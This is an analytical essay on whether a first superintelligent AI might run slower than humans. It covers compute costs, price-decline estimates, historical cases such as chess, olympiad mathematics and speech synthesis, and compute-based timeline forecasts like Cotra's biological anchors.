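The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated how scarce such a system might be in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*. He imagined a system as good as the top human experts but ten times as expensive, and a company that could afford $15 million of compute an hour. He got the second figure by taking OpenAI's spending at the time, about $5 billion a year, and tripling it each year for three years. If an expert costs $300 an hour and the AI works about four hours for every hour a person works, the company gets

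$15 million ÷ $300 ÷ 10 × 4 = 20,000 expert equivalents

Greenblatt contrasted this with earlier estimates of tens or hundreds of millions, and wrote that the first such systems could be "very expensive (and potentially slow)". But 20,000 top experts is a large workforce. On his figures, the company could afford to run at least one copy at human speed unless an hour of the system's thought cost more than $15 million, or 50,000 times the expert's rate. He also pointed out that a company might get more value by using less compute on each task and completing more tasks.

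The shortage may be brief or mild. When a commenter asked how long it would last, Greenblatt said three months or less seemed plausible. The commenter thought such a short delay would make little strategic difference. Greenblatt disagreed, because once costs fell, the money that had bought expert-level systems could buy substantially superhuman ones.

Developers could also do the extra inference during training, so that the finished system needs much less of it. Ord's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search that ran the network thousands of times found better ones. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search, and repeated the process for 40 days and 29 million games. By the end, the network could play at about the level of a human professional without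 search, with a rating of 3,055. It still needed search to play far better than any human. With search, its rating was 5,185, while the best humans were in the low 3,000s.

A similar method might work for language models, but Ord thought the gains could stop early or require ever larger models. If language models followed the same pattern as AlphaGo Zero, a developer could have many copies of a human-level system and still have to ration the compute for superhuman work.

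### When a shortage would slow a mind down

A shortage of compute would produce a slow system if the system were a single enormous model that nobody had to train on the same hardware. The clearest case is a detailed brain emulation. An ordinary model is unlikely to get that large because training it would take too long. The 145,000 H100s in the example have about 13,000 terabytes of memory. At one byte per weight, a trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte, so a model would have to be about 13,000 times larger to fill that memory. Training it on the same amount of text would take over 3,500 years on the same chips. A design that uses only a few of its weights for each token could need less compute to train, but many copies could then share one set of weights.

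Search can slow a system down when the search has to finish before the system can answer. If the work divides evenly among the chips, the search has to be extremely large before a shortage of chips causes much delay. On its high setting, o3 used 57 million tokens for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. If each token took as much computing as in the example, all the chips together could process them in two seconds at the training rate, or 20 seconds at a tenth of that rate.

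If the search can't be split into parts that run in parallel, the wait can be long even when the compute is affordable. Ord noted that a developer with only one question could let the model generate trillions of tokens before the cost was noticeable compared with that of training. But a single chain of 10 trillion tokens, written at 60 tokens a second, would take more than 5,000 years. The system would be slow even though it used only a tiny share of its developer's chips.

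A developer might also need most of its chips for something else. Dean expected the leading AI company to use only 6% of its compute to run AI researchers throughout 2027. By the end of the year, 35% would go to their experiments, 22% to generating training data, 20% to training and 13% to customers. In the worked example, 6% of the chips would still support about 17,000 human-speed copies at the lower efficiency. A developer that needed more chips could try to rent them, since much of the world's AI compute is outside the leading companies, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

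It would be hard to give the example model so few chips that it ran slowly. Storing its weights alone takes 12 H100s, and at two human-speed copies per chip, those could run about 24 copies. To slow a copy down, the developer would have to make the chips serve many more users at once or keep interrupting the model to run other jobs.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that an AI company might choose not to run an automated researcher whose ideas were no better than those of the best human researcher. Running one would take chips away from experiments, and a shortage of compute for experiments already limits research. This could delay the use of a human-level system, but it is a poor reason to withhold chips from a superintelligence whose ideas were much better than any human's.

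## Why developers might build a slow system anyway

If the first superintelligence needs a very long search or a detailed brain emulation, someone still has to decide that it is worth running. Moravec doubted that anyone would tie up a supercomputer to imitate one person, but he was considering a machine no better than a person. In a passage that Grace quoted, he wanted the biggest machines kept for "urgent physical and mathematical problems nothing else can touch", which are the problems a slow superintelligence would be used for.

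### Problems that can wait

More staff or more time can make up for slow work, but neither helps with a problem that people cannot solve at all. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a possible example in *FrontierMath Erdős*. In 1931 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked about sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The first *n* powers of two form such a set. Erdős suspected that the largest member of any such set of *n* numbers is at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. In 2026 GPT-6 Astra disproved this, taking 27 hours on one attempt and 84 on another. People might have managed it eventually, but they had failed for 95 years, so a machine that needed five years would still have been useful.

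Designs and research plans, unlike proofs, go out of date. Three months of full-time human work is about 500 hours. A machine running day and night at a tenth of human speed would finish that work in seven months. A bridge design would probably still be usable by then, but a plan for AI research might not be. At a hundredth of human speed, the same work would take nearly six years.

### What an hour of slow thought has to be worth

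Grace calculated in 2015 that a computer should be worth around $1 million if it lasts three years and replaces a worker who costs $50 an hour. The calculation assumes that the machine works around the clock, for a total of 26,280 hours, which comes to about $1.3 million. It leaves out the cost of electricity and staff. At 40 hours a week, the same machine would be worth only about $310,000.

To apply this to a slow system, multiply by the speed multiple *s* and replace the wage with *V*, the value of one hour of the system's thought:

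most the hardware can cost = 26,280 × *s* × *V*

| Speed multiple | Value of an hour's thought | Most the hardware can cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $1.3 million |
| 0.1 | $50 | $130,000 |
| 0.1 | $5,000 | $13 million |
| 0.1 | $500,000 | $1.3 billion |
| 0.01 | $500,000 | $130 million |

A slow system that thinks no better than a person is worth building only if its hardware is cheap, and cheap hardware could usually run more than one such system. At a tenth of human speed, a system that needs a billion-dollar cluster would do 2,628 hours of thinking in three years, a little more than one person's working year. To justify the cluster, that thinking would have to be worth over a billion dollars. A new drug or a much better chip design could be worth that much, but few other things would be.

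The table also makes the slow system look too good by comparing it with a person. Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. If so, customers will already have a cheaper and probably faster AI that does nearly everything the slow one can. *V* is then only how much more the slow system's answers are worth than the cheaper system's, which would be close to nothing for most work.

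### When the training is already paid for

The decision is easier for a developer that has just trained a system, because the training money is already spent. In the worked example from the previous section, the developer trained its model on 145,000 H100s for 100 days, which cost about $700 million at Erdil's assumed rate of $2 per chip per hour. Suppose the finished system needs all those chips to think at a tenth of human speed. Running it for a week would cost another $49 million, or 7% of the training cost, and would produce as much thought as about 17 hours at human speed.

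Almost any developer would spend 7% more to find out what they had made, but running the system for a year would cost $2.5 billion. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that the cost of training a model is spread across its users, so it shrinks per user as their number grows, while the cost of running the model does not. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that developers can increase inference compute only until the system costs too much to be useful. The money already spent on training is therefore a good reason to try the system but a weak reason to offer it as a service.

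A short trial of a slow system might be enough to attract more investment. Seventeen hours of superhuman thought could settle a famous open problem, which would show engineers that the approach works and give investors a reason to fund a cheaper version. OpenAI and Anthropic already use complex mathematics to market their best models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

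Developers could also use the slow system to help produce its successor, most directly by training a smaller model on its answers. A commenter on *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models*, a LessWrong post from the GPT-3 era, argued that the most reliable way to get a small, fast, cheap model is through a big, slow, expensive one. The post's writer was less optimistic and pointed to a Google experiment in which a model five times smaller than its teacher lost most of the larger model's advantage. The commenter replied that in the same experiment, a student with 99% of the teacher's weights removed still kept about a third of that advantage.

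How well a slow system can teach a successor depends on why it is slow. If it reasons in long chains and the developer has spare chips, thousands of copies can write training examples at once. If one copy takes up the whole cluster, 17 hours of thought a week will probably produce too few examples to teach a successor much. The developer would then have to hope that the system finds a way to run with less computation.

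### What slow, costly attempts have cost in practice

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) contains the most complete public record of such spending. The benchmark has 68 conjectures that Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt per conjecture and must stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours.

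Epoch AI tested five leading models, and only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved anything. It disproved one conjecture in 15 hours for $218 and proved another in 16 hours for $247. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000. Astra's attempts could exceed the $300 limit because OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI tracked spending using those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Attempts that hit the limit actually cost $545 to $572. Astra also disproved Erdős's 1931 conjecture in this run, but Epoch AI did not count that result in the score because it had cost $405.

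Epoch AI then made many more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varied set-ups, which brought the total to five solved conjectures. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture. The 14 successful attempts took between 5 and 84 hours each and accounted for less than $4,600 of this. Epoch AI also made 172 unsuccessful attempts on 56 of the other conjectures.

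Some of the expense came from writing proofs in Lean. An earlier OpenAI proof about another Erdős problem was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI was also measuring a model, not trying to profit from its answers, so its spending is better evidence of what hard problems cost than of why a developer would pay.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is better evidence about motives. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI says an internal model more capable than Astra proved that it can. On 1 September OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and it set its model to work on all those still open. The group of about 10,000 agents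 that solved Navier–Stokes finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost of the proof in the "millions of dollars". The prize is worth $1 million and OpenAI does not intend to claim it, so the company was not paying for the answer to sell it. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was curious whether its own could too. The account of how the agents found the proof comes from OpenAI, and a mathematician who had worked on related equations with an Anthropic researcher has questioned whether OpenAI's effort was independent of theirs.

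Developers have also spent much smaller sums on uncertain results. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic had spent $100,000 on tokens while looking for weaknesses in cryptography. He also reported OpenAI's claim that it had solved ten problems for less than $2,000 each, all of which had gone at least a decade without progress on their main result. Willison pointed out that OpenAI did not disclose how many problems it had paid for without solving, which matters because failures took about 98% of Epoch AI's money.

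In all these cases, somebody paid a lot without knowing whether an answer would come, but the wait was short. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. A single copy writing 60 tokens a second would have needed nearly 70 years to write that many. OpenAI paid for thousands of copies and had its proof in four days. This is good evidence that developers will pay for an expensive system, but much weaker evidence that they will accept a slow one.

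### The case against running it

Running the slow system would take up chips that could serve paying customers. The $49 million cost of a week's trial already accounts for this lost revenue if others would pay $2 an hour per chip to rent them. But a developer whose own products earn $10 per chip-hour would give up about $240 million in revenue that week. It would need a much better reason to run the slow system than a developer with idle chips would.

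Slow thought can also make a system a poor research tool. In the thread under *The first AI probably won't be very smart*, a commenter wrote that a programmer's productivity depends heavily on how quickly they learn whether a fix works. The loss depends on how much of each cycle of thinking and testing is spent thinking. Suppose a researcher thinks for nine minutes and then runs a one-minute test. A system that thinks at a tenth of human speed would take 91 minutes to do the same. If the researcher thinks for an hour and then runs a day-long experiment, the cycle grows only from 25 hours to 34. A slow mind would therefore be much less of a handicap in biology or materials science than in programming.

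The developers of a slow system would have the same trouble when testing the system itself. At a hundredth of human speed, a test that would take a person a working day of thought would take the system about a month. The developers would probably do most of their debugging on a smaller, faster version, which is another reason to expect a weaker system to appear first.

High running costs could also limit the system's initial impact, as Ord argued. *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models* had made the same point using GPT-3's prices. GPT-3 cost 6 cents per 750 words. If the price rose in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with a thousand times as many would cost $60 for the same length, about as much as a good human writer. The post suggested that a model would need more copies than there are people before it transformed the economy, which would require building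 many new supercomputers. It later added that running costs might be a bottleneck, and that nobody knew how they would develop.

Commenters thought this overstated both the cost and the delay. By one estimate, GPT-3's price was about 250 times the cost of the hardware it used, so the $60 would cover roughly 24 cents of computing. Another commenter agreed that if a human-level model appeared overnight, a hardware shortage would slow its spread, but doubted that the shortage would last long. At one point in 2016, the best Go programs cost more to run than human Go masters, but according to the thread this lasted a few months. Despite the cost and delay, a developer would still have reason to build the system, because the developer can profit from a few very valuable answers without transforming the economy.

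### When waiting beats building

Any problem that can wait for a slow mind can also wait for cheaper hardware. Suppose a fixed budget buys hardware that would need *W* years for some job, and that hardware prices fall tenfold every four years, the rate Grace found in 2015. If the developer waits *t* years before buying, the job finishes after

*t* + *W* × 10^(−*t*/4) years

A job that would take ten years on today's hardware finishes soonest if the developer waits three years to start it. The new hardware then needs only 21 months, so the answer arrives after 4.8 years. Waiting helps only if the job would take more than 21 months on today's hardware. If the cost of computing an answer fell tenfold every year, through better algorithms as well as cheaper chips, that threshold would drop to about five months.

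The formula applies only when the system is slow because of limited total compute rather than limited serial speed. It also assumes that the developer cannot move a half-finished job to new hardware. If the developer can, starting at once is never slower than waiting. In the ten-year example, the old hardware would complete 30% of the work in the three years before the new hardware arrived, and the developer would have to decide whether that head start was worth the price.

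At the 2015 rate, prices fall about 44% in a year, so delaying a $10 million run by a year saves about $4.4 million. The developer should wait unless having the answer a year earlier is worth more than that.

Anyone who only wanted Epoch AI's conjectures settled would have done better to wait. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which in early October published results on 372 of the 4,000 problems it had tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If each failed attempt cost as much as a success, the total comes to between $1,100 and $11,000 per result, compared with Epoch AI's $44,000 a few weeks earlier. The fall in cost is uncertain because the two sets of problems differ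 in difficulty and OpenAI claims a full solution to only 63% of its 372. But if Epoch AI had waited until October, it could have learned the answers to several of the conjectures it failed to solve without spending anything.

It could do so only because OpenAI had not waited. A developer with close rivals risks losing credit, customers or investors to whoever runs a slow system first, and those losses can easily exceed what it would save by waiting for cheaper hardware. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort on the day it heard the rumours. A developer has little reason to build a slow system if it has no close rivals and its problem will be just as valuable to solve in three years.

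## How soon a slow first system would speed up

A developer that builds a slow system can expect it, or a successor with the same abilities, to get faster. Suppose the first version is *k* times slower than a person, and the speed its developer can afford grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years its speed multiple is *g*^*t* ÷ *k*, which reaches 1 when *g*^*t* = *k*. Taking logarithms gives the wait:

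*t* = ln *k* ÷ ln *g* years

| Yearly gain in affordable speed (*g*) | 10 times too slow | 100 times too slow | 1,000 times too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (doubling every 18 months) | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| 5 | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 50 | 7 months | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |

jpaulson expected the first human-level thought to be 100 times too slow. If speed doubles every 18 months, as the commenter who disagreed with jpaulson assumed, such a system would stay slower than a person for ten years. With tenfold gains it would catch up in two. The table also shows that a mistake about *g* usually matters more than a mistake about *k*. If the system turns out to be 1,000 times too slow rather than 100, tenfold yearly gains cover the difference in one more year.

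A developer can also speed up the system by spending more on hardware. If it triples its hardware budget every year while chips double in computing power every 18 months, *g* is about 4.8, and the ten years fall to three. This works only while extra chips make a single copy of the system faster, which they stop doing beyond a certain number.

A brain emulation would probably have to rely mostly on better hardware to speed up, at least until researchers learned which details they could leave out. Grace found in 2015 that the price of computing was falling tenfold every four years. An electrophysiology emulation running on the first Colossus cluster at 1% of its peak performance would run at 1/10,000 of human speed. At Grace's rate, it would take 16 years to reach human speed on the same budget.

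### How fast the price of a fixed ability falls

Nobody can measure *g* for a superintelligence. The closest evidence is how quickly existing AI abilities get cheaper, and the published rates differ enormously.

Epoch AI made one of the best-known estimates by tracking the price per token of the cheapest model that reached a given benchmark score. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the study covered April 2023 to March 2025. The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the score and the benchmark. But newer models often reason at length, so an answer can be expensive even when each token is cheap. Epoch AI wrote in February 2026 that this made the study less than ideal as evidence, and that the study was probably unusually vulnerable to models trained to do well on benchmarks.

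Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, dealt with the first problem by multiplying the price of a token by the number of tokens each model used, which gave the cost of running a whole benchmark. They compared models with similar scores from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on a set of difficult science questions and 11.7 on competition mathematics. Their figure for software engineering was 4.7, but it rests on 13 data points, and its margin of error includes the possibility of no fall.

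Roodman and Bye (2026) give the highest recent estimate of this kind in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks and found that its price fell thirteenfold each year. The price fell by a factor of 16 to 19 a year for mathematics and 7 to 10 for games.

In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), the Oxford economist Louis Yiven Zhu found a much slower decline. Zhu built a price index like those statistical agencies use for computers. It covers the whole range of models on sale rather than just the cheapest, and adjusts list prices for capability. The adjusted price per token fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026.

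The last column of the table shows how long something would take to become a hundred times cheaper at each rate, according to the waiting-time formula.

| What the estimate follows | Fall each year | Time to fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token, cheapest model at a given score | 9 to 900 times | 8 months to 2.1 years |
| Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | 5 to 10 times | 2 to 2.9 years |
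| Cheapest way to reach a given score | 13 times | 1.8 years |
| Quality-adjusted price per token, all models | 1.7 times | 9 years |
| Quality-adjusted price per completed task | no clear fall | unknown |

The last row, also Zhu's, doesn't mean that tasks have stopped getting cheaper. Zhu had only one count of the tokens each model used per task, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. The data also covered just 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch AI's study, so they can't show whether Epoch AI is right.

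Part of the disagreement is about which models to include. Someone who only wants a given job done will switch to the cheapest model that can do it, and most models on sale are not the cheapest. But the choice of models can't explain the whole disagreement, because even the cheapest models in Zhu's data got cheaper by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.3 a year. Those figures are per token, so they miss any saving from shorter answers.

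Prices also fall faster at higher levels of ability. Gundlach and colleagues found that they fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores on the science questions but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. New abilities also get cheaper faster than old ones. According to Roodman and Bye, the price of reaching a score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slowed steadily between those two figures, a hundredfold fall would take about 16 months. In their most striking example, the price of scoring 75% on the science questions fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to about 0.04 cents within 18 months.

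The fastest rates are for falling prices, so they may overstate how quickly a superintelligence would speed up, even though it would be new and at the top of any scale. A slow system needs less computation or more hardware to run faster, whereas a price can also fall because a company gives up some of its profit margin. When only one company can do something, it can charge a premium that disappears once others catch up. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that Epoch AI's researchers consider this a plausible reason for the steep early fall in prices.

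The prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a better guide to the underlying gain because competition keeps them close to the cost of the hardware. Gundlach and colleagues found that these prices fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year. They attribute a factor of about three to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware. At 4.6 times a year, a system that was 100 times slower than people for lack of compute would reach human speed in three years. This seems a better central estimate than the 16 months, although the margin of error on the 4.6 is roughly 2 to 11.

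In February 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given job falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year, so a job that costs $50,000 at first might cost $500 two years later. It gave two reasons why this fall could slow. Below some size a model is probably too small to be generally capable, however well its developers train it, and small models that learned by imitating larger ones tend to fail more easily on unfamiliar work. Some of the measured fall may therefore come from benchmarks that overstate what such models can do.

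Developers might also use the savings to make systems more capable rather than faster. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as a given level of ability became cheaper. Developers have used cheaper computation largely to reach higher scores. If they continue to do so, a fast system could match the abilities of a slow superintelligence within a few years, while the newest and most capable system was still slow.

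### Why cheaper doesn't always mean faster

Serving more users on each chip makes tokens cheaper but slower, and when chips get cheaper, operators often use them to run more copies of a model rather than faster ones. Smaller models and shorter reasoning reduce both the cost of an answer and the time it takes.

In an example from Epoch AI, the time needed for a task may have fallen a good deal more than the price. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to reach that score. Its tokens cost more, so the total price fell only threefold. If both models wrote equally fast, GPT-5.2 would have taken about a ninth as long, but it may be a larger model that writes each token more slowly.

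Measured writing speeds are less encouraging, since the best models still write at close to the 50 tokens a second that Erdil calculated in January 2024. Over the longer run, though, models have also become far larger, which tends to slow them down. Ord estimates that the number of parameters grew 4,000-fold over about seven years.

Speed at a fixed level of ability has improved more. In June 2026 Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is more capable than any model from early 2024, wrote 222 tokens a second. That is 4.4 times the 2024 speed, an increase of about 1.9 times a year. At that rate, a system 100 times too slow would need about seven and a half years to catch up if it used the same number of tokens per answer. It would take less time if developers also shortened its reasoning or used a fast mode or a special chip.

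The rate that applies therefore depends on why the system is slow. If it has too little compute and its work divides well among chips, it could plausibly get around five times faster each year. If it is slow because it has to write a long chain of reasoning, cheaper hardware alone does little, and how soon it speeds up depends on whether someone finds a way to reach the same answers in fewer steps.

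### Chess, olympiad mathematics and speech

In a few cases, machines could do a task well but more slowly than people, and only later reached human speed. The table gives the original and later speeds for three of these cases.

| Task | First machine | Human pace | Later machine | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champion-level chess on a desktop | about 3 hours a move in 1997 (estimated) | about 3 minutes a move | human pace in 2006 | 9 years |
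| Olympiad mathematics | up to 3 days a problem in 2024 | 4.5 hours for three problems | within the same limit in 2025 | 1 year |
| Natural-sounding speech | 50 seconds for each second of sound in 2016 | 1 second | 0.05 seconds in 2017 | about 1 year |

The three-hour figure for chess is an estimate. In the comments on his post, Erdil rated the commercial chess programs of 1997 at 2,400 to 2,500, while Kasparov's rating was about 2,800. By a common rule of thumb, a program of that era gained around 60 points each time its thinking time doubled. Closing a 350-point gap therefore takes nearly six doublings, or about 60 times as long. IBM's Deep Blue didn't need the extra time because its special-purpose hardware could examine about 200 million positions a second.

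If speed doubles every 18 months, the formula predicts that a program 60 times too slow will catch up in about nine years. In late 2006 the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost a match to Deep Fritz, a commercial program running on a computer with two ordinary processors. The prediction came close to this date partly by luck, because programs had improved as well as chips, and larger machines had already drawn matches with Kramnik and Kasparov in 2002 and 2003.

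Later tests suggest that the desktop computers of 1997 were already fast enough to play at Kasparov's level with better programs. In 2020 a LessWrong user, hippke, estimated that Stockfish 8, an engine released in 2016, could have matched him on a desktop computer from 1994. Such programs would have made the slow period unnecessary, but nobody knew how to write them then.

The mathematics example is closer to current systems. In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The programs solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. The programs solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others. People also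 had to translate the problems into the formal language Lean first.

A year later, DeepMind entered a version of its Gemini model that reasoned in ordinary language. It scored 35 points within the contest's time limit, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI reported the same score from an experimental model under the same limit. A problem that took three days in 2024 would have had to be solved within a single 4.5-hour session, so the speedup on the hardest solved problems was probably at least sixteenfold in a year. This comparison is rough because the problems change every year. Neither company said how much hardware it used in 2025, so the newer systems could have been faster without being cheaper to run.

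Speech synthesis is the clearest example of a serial limit that researchers removed. Listeners preferred WaveNet, which DeepMind announced in September 2016, to older synthetic voices, but it produced sound one sample at a time. Each second of speech needed 16,000 samples, and every one depended on those before it. By October 2017, Google had a version that ran 1,000 times faster and used it in its voice assistant. DeepMind had trained a second network to imitate the first while producing all its samples at once. A slow superintelligence might train a faster successor in a similar way. Some of WaveNet's original slowness was simply inefficiency. In early 2017, researchers at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, reported a smaller system of the same kind that ran faster than real time.

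In chess, mathematics and speech, people got faster systems by writing a new program or training a new model. AI prices follow a similar pattern. Zhu found that the list price of an existing model hardly changes after its release, and that most of the fall in prices comes in the few months when important new models arrive. February and September 2025 account for half of the total fall. The speed of a slow superintelligence might therefore stay about the same for a year and then jump when a successor appeared, so the smooth growth in the formula is only an average.

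### Whether those cases are typical

One objection is that all three are narrow tasks chosen after the fact. They are famous because machines became good at them, and tasks on which machines stayed slow get less attention. Each of the three also has a clear goal against which researchers could test their systems thousands of times, an advantage that general intelligence may not have.

The chess example also depends on a period when computers got faster very reliably. A commenter on Erdil's post noted that Moore's law alone would have made machines much faster at almost any task they had mastered 20 years earlier. That is weak evidence about the next 20 years. The mathematics and speech examples are better evidence, because hardware can't have improved nearly enough in one year to explain them.

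Commenters on Erdil's post also disagreed about whether a superhuman but slow AI had ever existed. One participant, who held that computers do every task they can do far faster than people, could not think of an example. Erdil offered the desktop chess programs of 1997, given enough time.

The participant doubted this. People gain more from extra time than those programs did, because they examine fewer moves but choose them better. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, the best humans stayed ahead of computers for longer. A home computer of 1997 might also have had only 16 megabytes of memory, which it could have filled long before its time was up.

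A third commenter pointed out that the two were making different comparisons. Erdil was comparing a program given a huge amount of time with a person given the normal amount, while the other participant was giving both the program and the person more time. By Erdil's standard, slow superhuman chess has existed since someone first described a program that searches every possible line of play, even though such a program would take longer than the age of the universe to choose a move.

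Both comparisons are useful for thinking about a slow superintelligence. In a contest, a system that needs 60 times as long as its opponent will lose if the opponent gets the same extra time. But people have already had extra time on a scientific problem they have failed to solve for decades, so a slow machine that solves it is superhuman by either standard.

Erdil's other reply was that the claim about AI always being fast was close to a tautology, because people don't say AI can do a task until it beats the best humans under normal conditions. Nobody described past amateur-level Go programs as superhuman but very slow, although in principle the description would have fitted. He thought a more careful version of the claim had some truth. As AI approaches the level of the best humans, the extra computing it needs to match them shrinks quickly, so it goes from much slower than people to much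 faster in a short time. On this view, a slow period usually occurs, but it is brief and people rarely notice it.

Erdil added that gaining speed usually means losing quality. A model with fewer layers writes faster but less well, which is part of why GPT-3.5 responded more quickly than GPT-4. Similarly, a calculator is much faster than GPT-4 because it does much less. If this is right, systems for narrow tasks such as chess and speech will tend to speed up sooner than generally intelligent ones. Another commenter expected language models that could do research on their own to be 10 to 100 times faster than people, unless they needed extensive search to do it.

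Brain simulation is a counterexample, since it has remained slow for more than a decade. The K computer's 2013 network ran 2,482 times slower than real time. If the slowdown had grown in proportion to the number of synapses, the network that Lu and colleagues simulated in 2023 would have run about 10,700 times slower than real time on the K computer. On the hardware they used, it ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Speed therefore increased about 1.6-fold a year, almost exactly a doubling every 18 months. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different neuron models and hardware. But at that rate, a network like the one from 2023 would not run in real time until 2032 or 2033, about 20 years after the K computer run.

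## How chip supply and better algorithms set the date

Most quantitative forecasts of advanced AI assume that a system appears once developers have enough effective compute to produce it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines the gain from better algorithms as the factor by which they cut the training compute needed to reach a given ability. If a new method lets a developer match an old model with a tenth of the training, the developer's effective compute rises tenfold on the same chips. More generally:

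effective compute = spending × computing work per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The yearly growth rates multiply too. If each year spending grows 2.4-fold, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing, and algorithms become three times as efficient, then effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a system that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute would be three years away.

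### When accepting a slow system brings the date forward

A developer needs enough compute to train the system and enough to run one copy at an acceptable speed. The date is when the developer first has enough for both. Accepting a slower system reduces only the compute needed to run it. The table uses made-up requirements and assumes that the compute available for both training and running grows tenfold a year.

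| Type of system | Wait for training | Wait to run at human speed | Arrival at human speed | Arrival at a hundredth of human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that is cheap to run | 3 years | none | 3 years | 3 years |
| Model that relies on enormous searches | 3 years | 5 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| Brain emulation, which needs no training | none | 4 years | 4 years | 2 years |

In the first row, accepting a slower system wouldn't bring the date forward, because the model doesn't exist until the third year and runs at full speed as soon as it does. In the second row, accepting a system a thousand times too slow wouldn't bring the date any earlier than accepting one a hundred times too slow, because training takes three years either way.

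The blog post *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017) gives an example based on running costs. It estimates that matching a human mind would plausibly take 10^16 to 10^22 FLOP per second, which cost $1,000 to $1 billion an hour at 2015 prices. It assumes that organisations would wait until the price fell to between $100,000 and $1 million an hour. At the top of the range, reaching $100,000 would require a 10,000-fold fall. If each tenfold fall took 12 years, the wait would last until 2063. A buyer who accepted a hundredth of human speed would need a hundredth of the hardware and could start in 2039.

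But the hardware became affordable in about 2017 under the post's middle figures of 10^19 FLOP per second and $500,000 an hour. Nobody had human-level AI that year, so if those figures were roughly right, the cost of running it was not the obstacle. The post addressed this by noting that training takes much more computing than running, and that developers would probably have to do something like raising a child, many times over, before they got a good enough starting point.

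Slowness can also help indirectly, because longer reasoning can make up for less training. By Ord's rule of thumb, reasoning a hundred times as long would replace a 25-fold increase in training compute, which would take about 17 months if effective compute grows tenfold a year. This substitution probably doesn't work for much harder tasks. On METR's tests, GPT-4o levels off at tasks that take a person about ten minutes, however many tokens it uses, while GPT-5 gets past two hours.

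### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published the most influential forecast of this kind in 2020. She wanted to know when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Her method had four main steps:

1. Estimate the computing needed to run a brain-sized model. Cotra started with Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP per second and multiplied by ten, because engineers' designs might be less efficient than evolution's.
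2. Estimate the computing needed to train it. Cotra used several comparisons with biology, her "anchors", and gave each a weight.
3. Project how fast algorithms would reduce that requirement, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how much the richest developer would spend.
4. Find the probability, for each year, that the affordable training run is large enough.

The anchors differ by a factor of about 10^17. At the low end, a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, does 10^24 FLOP. At the high end, Cotra put the computing done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history at about 10^41 FLOP. She gave most of her weight to estimates in between, which were based on how much data a brain-sized neural network would need. These estimates depend heavily on how long the model must act before it gets feedback on its performance. Feedback is immediate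 for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that runs a business.

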